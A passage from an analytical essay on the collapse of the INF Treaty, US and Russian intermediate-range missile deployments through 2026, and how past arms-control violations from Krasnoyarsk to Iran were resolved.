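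European governments had mixed views of the American withdrawal. Poland's foreign minister, Jacek Czaputowicz, said in February 2019 that a treaty does not exist if only one party observes it, and that NATO was right to support the American decision, but he also said that Poland did not want missiles on its own soil. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, whose government had done most to obtain the 60-day delay, called the end of the treaty "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations. But she complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed essentially for Europe, and that the Europeans were "left sitting there".

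Opponents of withdrawal were weaker on what to do instead. Sherman wanted to increase diplomatic pressure, which had achieved nothing in more than five years. Vaddi and Perkovich (2019), in *Statement on the INF Treaty and Recommendations for Managing the Fallout*, made the more practical proposal that the United States publicly test whether Russia was willing to comply. If it was not, Perkovich suggested countering the missile with conventional weapons on ships and aircraft, which the treaty had always allowed. This would not have forced Russia to give up the 9M729, but it would have kept a legal limit on how many more such missiles Russia could openly build, and it did not require any ally to host American ones.

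## What each side did once the treaty was gone, 2019 to 2026

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States launched a Tomahawk cruise missile from the ground on San Nicolas Island, off the coast of California. The missile hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon could move this quickly because it had started its research in late 2017 and was adapting an existing missile, which the navy had fired from ships for decades.

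The American test used an Mk-41, the launcher Russia had complained about in Romania. Putin said the test proved that the United States could fire cruise missiles from its missile defence sites, while the Pentagon said the system it had tested was not the one in Romania. The test showed that an Mk-41 on land can fire a Tomahawk if it has the right equipment. It did not show that the Romanian site had that equipment, but Russia could now reasonably suppose the United States knew how to add it. Had the treaty still been in force, the test would also have raised doubts about whether the Romanian launchers complied with its rules.

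### Where the American missiles went

The army built a system called Typhon around a variant of the Mk-41. It fires the Tomahawk and the SM-6, a naval missile that can hit aircraft, ships and targets on land. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, puts the Tomahawk's range at about 1,300 kilometres and the SM-6's at more than 500, though other published figures for the Tomahawk reach 1,600 or more. The army also developed Dark Eagle, a ground-launched missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound.

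A third weapon, the US Army's Precision Strike Missile, passed the old limit almost unnoticed. The army had designed it to fly no farther than 499 kilometres but tested it beyond that distance in October 2021. The missile is launched from HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that the United States has in large numbers. The Russian foreign ministry pointed out that the treaty would therefore have banned every HIMARS launcher (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). The same rule had once threatened Russia's own Iskander launchers.

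The army and navy took these systems abroad, mostly for exercises.

| Date | System | Place | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Navy container launcher derived from the Mk-41 | Bornholm, Denmark | Exercise |
| April 2024 | Typhon | Philippines | First deployment there, for exercises |
| July 2025 | Typhon | Australia | Fired an SM-6 at a target at sea |
| July 2025 | Dark Eagle | Australia | First deployment abroad |
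| September 2025 | Typhon | Iwakuni, Japan | Training with American marines |
| May 2026 | Typhon | Philippines | Fired a Tomahawk at a target on land |
| August 2026 | Navy container launcher | Trondheim, Norway | Exercise |

Lariosa (2026) reports in *U.S. Army Anti-A2/AD, Maritime Strike Unit Fires Tomahawk Missile* that the Tomahawk in the Philippines flew about 630 kilometres, and counts at least five Typhon firings between 2024 and October 2026. Dark Eagle took longer, and a Pentagon official did not say it was ready for initial use until April 2026.

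Most of this activity took place in Asia, and the one firm plan for Europe fell through. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that an American battalion with Tomahawks, SM-6s and eventually Dark Eagle would begin rotating through Germany in 2026. The army formed the battalion in October 2025. In May 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided not to send it.

Liang's *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt* (2026) traces the decision to a public quarrel between Trump and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who had criticised the American and Israeli war against Iran. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, agrees that the quarrel triggered the decision but adds that the United States had used 850 Tomahawks in four weeks of that war and would need years to replace them. It also notes that Trump and Putin had spoken by phone days before the decision,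 though it has no evidence that they discussed the battalion. The shortage probably mattered, because Typhon fires the same Tomahawks as the navy's ships, so a new launcher on land gives the army another place to fire from but does not add missiles.

The battalion fired its first Tomahawk on 28 September 2026, in California. *The Army's main long-range missile battery in Europe fires new weapon* (Slayton, 2026) describes the test as part of a five-week training course. Seven years after leaving the treaty, the United States had no land-based missiles of the formerly banned range stationed in Europe.

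The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the planned US drawdown "tears this capability gap open again" (Höller 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*). Germany had formally asked to buy Typhon launchers in July 2025, but ten months later a German official would not say whether Washington had answered. Germany is also working with France, Italy, Poland, Sweden and Britain on a European missile, but the official would not promise that it would be ready before 2030.

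In 2014, Pifer and others predicted that allies would refuse to host such missiles. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany agreed to host them, but the American government backed out.

### Russia's moratorium

In 2019 Putin promised that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and he invited the United States to make the same promise. The United States and its NATO allies rejected the offer almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia still insisted that the 9M729 could not fly 500 kilometres, so it did not count that missile under the promise. A mutual moratorium on Russia's terms would have let Russia keep its four 9M729 battalions while the United States deployed no intermediate-range missiles.

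In October 2020 Putin also proposed inspections. NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a small Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia could check that the launchers in Romania and Poland could not fire offensive missiles. Confirming that a missile is absent from a small area is much easier than proving how far it can fly, so this was more practical than the display at Kubinka. But NATO would have learned little about the danger. If the 9M729 has the 2,500-kilometre range that CSIS estimates, it can hit Berlin from the Moscow region. Russia was not offering to show the bases where American intelligence believed the missiles were.

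Russia changed the terms again in a draft agreement of December 2021, which would have barred both countries from stationing such missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other's territory. Because a 9M729 in western Russia cannot hit the United States, Russia could have kept its missiles within range of Europe, while the United States would have had to keep its own out of both Europe and Asia.

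NATO had good reasons to reject each of these offers as written, but it may have been wrong to leave the subject alone for so long. The United States had no land-based missiles ready to deploy in 2019 or 2020, so it would have given up little by accepting a temporary freeze, and NATO could have answered the Kaliningrad proposal by asking to visit the 9M729 bases instead. The American counterproposal of January 2022 did ask for access to two Russian bases, but Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and the United States broke off the talks.

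On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. According to *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*, from the state news agency TASS, the ministry said the United States had been moving missile systems of the kind the moratorium covered to Europe and the Asia-Pacific region since 2023 and was close to deploying them permanently. The ministry left the choice of "response measures" to Russia's leaders. Russian officials had warned during Typhon's first deployment to the Philippines that the deployment would end the moratorium.

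The announcement ended a voluntary promise, as the treaty itself had lapsed six years earlier. Some later accounts get these dates wrong. AgoraVox's *La Russie lève son moratoire sur les missiles* (2026) puts the announcement in August 2026, and EUISS writes that the treaty expired in 2021.

The moratorium had not restrained Russia much. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists think Russia may have formed a fifth 9M729 battalion after 2019. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine. On 1 August 2025, three days before the foreign ministry's announcement, Putin said that serial production of the Oreshnik had begun. The American deployments gave Russia a reason to end the moratorium, but Russia had clearly been preparing for that already.

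### The 9M729 in Ukraine

Russia repeatedly fired the 9M729 at Ukraine from 21 August 2025, according to Ukrainian officials. In late October, Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* published the first official confirmation of the missile's use, from Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha. A second senior official said that Russia had fired it 23 times since August and twice in 2022, and a military source said that one launched on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The Russian defence ministry did not immediately reply to Reuters.

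These figures all come from Ukraine, which was at war with Russia and had an interest in showing that Russia was using a weapon comparable to the Tomahawks it was then requesting from the United States. The physical evidence is more independent. Reuters reviewed photographs of debris from an attack on 5 October that killed four people in Lapaiivka, a village in western Ukraine. Two of the fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, who had identified the missile from Russian publications in 2015, examined the photographs with other analysts and found that the engine, its panelling and a tube containing cables looked as he would expect.

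Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so if the missile was launched from Russia, it flew farther than both the treaty's limit and the 480 kilometres Russia had claimed, whether or not the Ukrainian figure of 1,200 is right. The main alternative is that Russia launched it from Belarus, which is much closer.

This is stronger public evidence than anything the United States released before it left the treaty. A 9M729 that flies 600 kilometres in combat settles the question of range, at least for the missile Russia has now, without anyone having to prove that two different tests used the same type of missile.

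But it cannot prove what the missile could do when Russia tested it between 2008 and 2015, because Russia was free to enlarge the fuel tank after the treaty's ban ended in August 2019. At the earlier rough estimate of a quarter of a kilogram of fuel per kilometre, a missile needs about 180 kilograms more fuel to fly 1,200 kilometres than to fly 480. That fuel would take up roughly another metre and a quarter of the missile's length. Engineers could have made room for it in six years by lengthening the missile or shrinking the warhead.

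Russia may have secretly redesigned the missile, but the American explanation is more likely. A redesign would mean that Russia built a short-range missile that barely improved on the 9M728, defended it through a dispute that ended the treaty, and then turned it into the missile the Americans had described, without changing its name. If the two launches in 2022 happened, Russia would also have had to finish the redesign within about three years, although Reuters reported no distances for those flights. The combat evidence makes the 2014 accusation considerably more credible, but only the American tracking data or the Russian test records could prove it.

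The missile's military value in Ukraine is modest, since Russia already had long-range cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. Lewis said the 9M729 could approach from different directions, making air defence harder, and added to the number of missiles Russia could fire. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London said Russia could launch it from safer places deep inside the country. William Alberque of the Pacific Forum, another research institute, saw the launches as pressure on Ukraine during peace negotiations.

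### The Oreshnik and Belarus

The American government has said that the Oreshnik derives from the RS-26, the ballistic missile that fell outside the treaty because Russia had once flown it 5,800 kilometres. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes it as the first two stages of a Yars, a Russian intercontinental missile, with a payload of up to six nuclear warheads, and estimates its range at about 3,500 kilometres. Like the SS-20, it can carry several nuclear warheads and hit most of Europe from Russian territory. The missile that hit Dnipro carried 36 inert metal darts instead of warheads.

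In August 2025 President Alexander Lukashenko said that Belarus would host the Oreshnik missile from 2026. By that December, Lewis and two colleagues had identified the likely site from satellite images. It was a former airfield called Krichev-6, five kilometres from the Russian border. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of Russia's 101st Missile Brigade, which has the Oreshnik, were in Belarus (Murdoch 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus*).

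Belarus officially calls hosting the Oreshnik missile a "forced measure", according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *В Белоруссии назвали «вынужденной мерой» размещение «Орешника»* (2026). Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out which claims about the deployment outsiders still dispute. Satellite images, Belarusian statements and Ukrainian intelligence all suggest that Russia has probably stationed at least part of the system there, but how many missiles are ready to fire is uncertain.

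The move to Belarus hardly changes what the Oreshnik can hit, because the missile has a range of 3,500 kilometres and moved only five kilometres beyond the Russian border. The purpose is more likely political, to bind Belarus closer to Russia and to alarm neighbouring NATO countries.

### Norway, and talk of new limits

On 27 August 2026 an American transport aircraft delivered a navy container launcher to Trondheim, Norway, for an exercise called Atlantic City. The launcher is derived from the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawk missiles. On 7 September Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called the delivery another "highly destabilizing" step by NATO countries. She said that stationing such systems in Europe would "zero out" the conditions for talks with the United States on strategic weapons (Anzalone, 2026, *Russia Slams Deployment of Long-Range US Missile Launcher to Norway*).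 Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reported the same warning in *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026). Those talks had become more important because New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, had expired that February.

NTB's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag* reports that, according to Norwegian military spokesman Jonny Karlsen, the launcher was in Norway for only a couple of hours before the Americans flew it out. Zakharova's description of the visit as a deployment was therefore misleading. But Karlsen also said the visit was meant to show how quickly the United States could fly such a system to any part of the world, which explains why Russia would care about such a short visit.

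An agreement that covers only where missiles are is harder to enforce than a ban on owning them. The INF Treaty banned owning the missiles, so any that an inspector or satellite found was a violation. Under a moratorium on deployment, both sides could keep missiles and launchers at home and move them within a day. They would have to agree on whether an exercise counts as deployment, how long a visit may last, and whether a launcher without missiles counts.

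On 10 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that European diplomats were ready to discuss with Russia limits on deploying certain missiles and a revival of the Open Skies Treaty. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, adds that the diplomats doubted that the peace talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi would succeed. They mainly wanted a place in the negotiations, so that nobody would settle European security without them. The Trump administration was trying to persuade Moscow to admit them.

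This account comes from unnamed diplomats and is not a proposal. The Europeans have little to trade. In 1987 the Soviet Union gave up its missiles in return for the United States giving up missiles that were already in Europe. In 2026 the American battalion is staying in the United States and the European missile may not exist until after 2030, so for now the Europeans could mostly offer not to build or host missiles in the future.

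### Who gained

In Europe, Russia has done better than the United States since 2019. It kept the 9M729, probably added more, put the Oreshnik into production and used both in a war without breaking any treaty. The United States has no missiles of the same kind in Europe. Existing European cruise missiles can fly 300 to 500 kilometres, compared with 1,600 or more for the Tomahawk, and EUISS considers this a serious gap in Europe's ability to deter Russia. The imbalance is smaller if one counts American ships and aircraft, which can still hit Russian targets with missiles the treaty never covered. A later American government could also reduce Russia's advantage by reversing Hegseth's decision.

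The United States gained more in Asia. It has launched a Tomahawk from Philippine soil and taken Typhon to Japan, both of which the treaty would have banned, and China now has to look for mobile launchers on land as well as for ships and aircraft. This supports the view that China was a serious reason for leaving. But Typhon first went to the Philippines almost five years after the withdrawal, and later deployments have involved a few batteries that draw on a depleted stock of missiles.

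Ukraine and NATO's European members lost the most. Germany and Poland had no vote on ending the treaty, and they are now within range of more Russian missiles than in 2019. Ukraine had been bound by the treaty, and Russia has since attacked Ukrainian villages with the missile at the centre of the dispute.

It is hard to say how much of this the treaty would have prevented. Russia had already deployed the 9M729 while the treaty was in force, and a government prepared to invade Ukraine in 2022 would hardly have held back a missile to honor an agreement it was already breaking. The treaty might have made it more awkward for Russia to mass-produce the Oreshnik openly, although Russia could have argued that the missile was a version of the RS-26 and therefore exempt. The treaty would certainly have stopped Typhon. Since the United States has kept Typhon out of Europe anyway, it would mainly have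 given up the deployments in Asia by keeping the treaty until 2026.

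## What followed other discovered violations, 1983 to 2026

The INF Treaty ended with both countries dropping its limits. To see whether discovered cheating usually ends that way, this section looks at other disputes in which one party to an agreement formally accused another of breaking an arms limit. These disputes have ended in four ways: the violator corrected the violation after negotiation, the accuser complained but stayed in the agreement and so tolerated the violation, both sides abandoned the agreement, or the accuser coerced the violator with sanctions, threats of attack or force. Refusing to sign a new treaty until the violator complies counts as negotiation, not coercion, because it only withholds a benefit.

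Nobody seems to have published a dataset of violations and how they ended. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945 with its dates of signature and entry into force, but not whether anyone broke it. The cases below therefore illustrate possible outcomes but cannot show how often each occurs.

Most people who have studied such violations are pessimistic about resolving them. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) examined four disputes, over German rearmament after the First World War, a Soviet radar, and the weapons programmes of Iraq and North Korea. The violator complied without a war only in the radar dispute. They acknowledge that including only violations may skew their sample, but argue that few agreements have never been broken. CESIM and GCSP (2018), a French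 and a Swiss research centre, likewise wrote that attempts to resolve breaches had ended in "failures or dead ends".

These samples also make arms control look more fragile than it is, because they include only formal accusations, and diplomats sometimes settle a problem before anyone makes one. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe an example under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. START barred both countries from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type had to look different from the old one, and the RS-24 did not. Podvig and Woolf think the United States could have called this a violation, and a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds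 of extra warheads. Instead, the two countries agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's canister so that inspectors could tell the missiles apart. The United States never accused Russia, so the episode does not count as a dispute.

Most of the accusations here came from the United States, and an accusation does not prove a violation. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes the department's 2020 findings for offering little evidence. In most of the cases below, there is evidence beyond the accusation because the violator confessed, acted openly or let outsiders see the proof. The main exception is Iraq in 2003.

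### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that each country would remain vulnerable to retaliation and have no reason to strike first. It let each side build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could have helped guide interceptors across the whole country. Such radars took five to seven years to build and were impossible to hide, so the negotiators expected the construction of one to give plenty of warning that a country was preparing a banned defence.

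In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. Work had begun a year or two earlier, and one of its two buildings eventually rose to about 80 metres.

Within months, the United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar in the commission that the ABM Treaty had set up for such questions. The Soviet delegation answered that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Soviet government also made accusations about American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, as Russia's complaint about the Mk-41 launcher later did. The Soviet government offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on both of its radars,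 but the United States refused.

Soviet officials knew that their defence was false. In a note of 24 December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward. The following year the Soviet government let three members of the American Congress visit the site. The visitors doubted that the radar was useful for tracking objects in space, but also thought it unsuited to guiding interceptors. Former Soviet officials later said that its purpose was early warning. A legal site in the far north would have meant building on permafrost without good road or rail links, and they had expected Washington to treat the choice of Krasnoyarsk as a technicality.

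American pressure was inconsistent. In 1985 Reagan asked the Pentagon for possible responses to Soviet violations, and in 1986 he stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons. Koch and colleagues found no response directed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with old agreements was an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while the radar was still standing.

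After that, the United States held more firmly to its condition. When a review of the ABM Treaty ended without agreement in August 1988, it announced that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone and that it might declare a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviet Union had already offered in July to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. In September, Gorbachev suggested turning the site into an international space research centre. The United States rejected both offers.

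In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had broken the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began in May 1990, and the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) describes it as an attempt to clear the way for START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991. By February 1993 workers had cut the taller building from 19 storeys to five.

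### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or keeping biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military laboratory, killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the United States could not check. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, American officials had by 1985 formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, one of nine Soviet violations they claimed to have found.

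Better evidence came in October 1989, weeks after Gorbachev had given up the radar. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation in which thousands of people worked on weapons. The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Gorbachev in 1990. They probably did not go public because they were negotiating START and German reunification with him and did not want to weaken a leader they preferred to any likely successor.

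Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, and foreigners never got into Russia's main military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual report that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

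The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, and the United States has never proposed leaving it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and did not want them back, so it would have gained nothing from being released from its own obligations. Koch and colleagues expect countries to violate the convention but still consider it useful as a norm.

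### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and other plants it could use to make plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised it fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making weapons. The agreement grew out of an earlier violation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had found that North Korea was hiding part of its plutonium production, and the Clinton administration had considered bombing the reactor.

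By 2002 American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was secretly acquiring centrifuges to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The technology came from Pakistani black marketeers. American diplomats confronted North Korean officials that October, and the next month the United States and its partners stopped sending the country oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had been guarding. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. For years North Korea denied having an enrichment programme, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant.

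A 2014 Huffington Post opinion article in favor of keeping the INF Treaty blames the George W. Bush administration for this result. It argues that the Soviet Union had seemed just as unwilling to give up its radar in 1985, and that patient pressure might have worked on North Korea too if Washington had not wanted to overthrow its government. Koch and colleagues are less hopeful. They think Kim Jong Il believed his regime was at stake and sought compromise only temporarily, and only when he faced a military threat.

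The optimistic account probably overestimates what North Korea would have conceded on uranium, but the criticism of the American response does not depend on those concessions. In 2002 the freeze was still holding back North Korea's plutonium program, which was much further advanced. When Washington stopped meeting its own commitments in response to the cheating on uranium, it also lost the plutonium limit that North Korea was still observing.

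### Conventional forces and New START

Two agreements with Russia fell apart more slowly. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, limited tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Because it was fighting in Chechnya, Russia kept more equipment in the northern Caucasus than the treaty allowed and missed its 1995 deadline. In 1996 the other members accommodated Russia by redrawing the zone and giving it until 1999 to meet the new limits.

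A second dispute ended worse. In 1999 the members signed a revised treaty, and Russia promised to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO countries refused to ratify the revision until Russia had done so. Russia called this an excuse, and in December 2007 it suspended the original treaty, which has no clause permitting suspension. The United States and its allies kept sending Russia data about their forces until November 2011. Russia formally left in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty.

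New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, followed a similar course in less time. The United States and Russia had stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, then called off a meeting of the treaty's commission. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying. Three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to keep to the warhead limit.

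The United States responded in kind by withholding its own data and notifications and barring Russian inspectors. It kept its forces within the limit, and American officials thought that Russia had not exceeded it by a significant amount. The limit lapsed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Russia had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026). The American government wanted a better agreement that would include China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months. Those six months passed without serious negotiations. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should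 have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

New START would have ended on that day even if Russia had admitted every inspector, because the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The violation mattered because it left them without working inspections or regular meetings on which to build a successor treaty.

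### Iraq and Syria

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite regular IAEA inspections. The Council therefore gave its new inspectors much wider powers. Iraq obstructed them, and did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995.

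Several members of the Security Council lost interest within a few years and wanted to trade with Iraq again, but the United States and Britain did not. In December 1998 they bombed Iraq for four days because it was obstructing the inspectors. The inspectors had left the country just before the bombing and could not return for nearly four years. Koch and colleagues judge the bombing counterproductive. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq.

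American investigators then found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme that year. Defeat, sanctions and inspections had therefore achieved most of what the Council demanded long before the invasion, but Iraq had concealed so much that its accusers did not believe it. The war resolved the accusers' uncertainty more than it resolved the violations, although Koch and colleagues count Iraq as a case in which war resolved the violations, at an "enormous" price.

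The threat of force achieved more in Syria than the use of force did. On 21 August 2013 the Syrian army killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, in suburbs of Damascus. The United States prepared air strikes, but Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and within a month Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014.

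Syria kept some of its chemical weapons. Its forces used chlorine as a weapon from 2014 and sarin again in April 2017. The United States responded to the sarin attack by firing 59 Tomahawk missiles at a Syrian airbase, and it struck Syria again in April 2018, with Britain and France. Reported chemical attacks became rare afterwards, but by then the government was also winning the war and had less use for them. Full access for inspectors became possible only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

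Israel had already used force against a different Syrian violation in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. In 2011 the IAEA's board found that Syria had broken its obligation to declare the reactor. The attack ended the project, but Syria never gave inspectors a proper explanation, and for years they could not establish what else it might have hidden.

### Iran, where the withdrawal came first

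In Iran's case, the agreement's collapse caused the violations. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump, who called the deal too weak and too short, nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits openly, one after another. An agreement can therefore be abandoned without anyone having cheated first.

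On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attack nine days later. Together they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then stopped letting inspectors into the sites that had been attacked.

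The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes the memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed that its enriched uranium would at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all sanctions. The two sides left enrichment itself to a final deal, which they hoped to negotiate within 60 days. Fighting resumed two weeks after the signing, but the talks continued.

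Chatham House's *Will the US–Iran ceasefire hold?* (2026) finds "no clear-cut answer" to the question of who won. The state of the inspections in November 2026 suggests that the coercion had not restored compliance. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA admitted that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency also could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reports that American and Iranian officials were still negotiating quietly. Iran insisted that its uranium would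 stay in the country, according to the International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026).

Before the bombing, inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and where most of it was. The bombing destroyed machines that Iran could rebuild and left the outside world without that knowledge, much as the bombing of Iraq had done in 1998.

### How usual abandonment is

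| Dispute | When accusers learned of it | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | 1983 | Complaints, refusal to conclude START | Compliance restored from 1989 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Suspected from 1979, confirmed from 1989 | Private complaints, a few visits | Tolerated |
| North Korean uranium enrichment | 2002 | End of oil deliveries | Agreement abandoned by early 2003 |
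| Conventional forces in Europe | 1995 and 2007 | Looser limits, later an end to data exchange | Tolerated, then abandoned |
| New START inspections | 2022 | Formal finding, matching refusals | Checks abandoned in 2023, limits expired in 2026 |
| Iraqi weapons programmes | 1991 | Sanctions, inspections, bombing, invasion | Coerced |
| Syrian chemical weapons | 2013 | Threat of attack, later air strikes | Partly coerced |
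| Iranian enrichment (contrast) | 2019, after the American withdrawal | Sanctions, bombing, war | Agreement already abandoned, coercion inconclusive |

Abandonment is a common outcome, but these cases do not show that it is the usual one. Three of the agreements in the table ended this way, as did the INF Treaty. Accusers usually tolerated violations first, sometimes for decades. NATO took almost four years to stop sending Russia data, though it was receiving nothing in return. The Agreed Framework was unusual in collapsing within months.

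The evidence better supports the view that accusers rarely compel a violator to comply. No accuser in these cases forced a nuclear-armed state to give up a weapon it wanted. Accusers bombed or invaded only Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. North Korea had none in 1994 either, but it could have devastated Seoul with artillery, and the Clinton administration chose to negotiate.

Better detection would have changed few of these outcomes. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, which he says include those of the INF Treaty and New START. Russia openly closed its bases to New START inspectors. Iraq is the main exception, because better knowledge in 2003 would have removed the stated reason for the invasion.

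Outcomes depended heavily on how much the violation mattered to the violator. Koch and colleagues think differences in stakes and resolve may be the most important factor, and that Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il believed they were defending their own survival. A sanction that would persuade a government to give up a badly placed radar will not persuade it to risk being overthrown.

The accuser also needed something to trade. The United States could offer North Korea oil and reactors, but withdrew them. It had nothing it was willing to trade for Russia's return to New START inspections, because Putin had tied the suspension to Western support for Ukraine, which Washington would not give up for inspections. NATO did make a concession over the northern Caucasus, and obtained compliance by relaxing the limit.

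Koch and colleagues also conclude that agreements between two countries are easier to enforce than those with many members, because their one success was a two-country agreement. A single case is weak evidence, and the INF Treaty and New START count against the conclusion. A two-country treaty is also easier to end, whereas the conventions on chemical and biological weapons survived serious violations partly because their other members still wanted them.

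### Why the radar came down and the missile stayed

In both disputes, Moscow denied the violation for years, made accusations about American installations and offered a trade that Washington refused. The American response was mild each time, and many experts thought the violation had little military importance.

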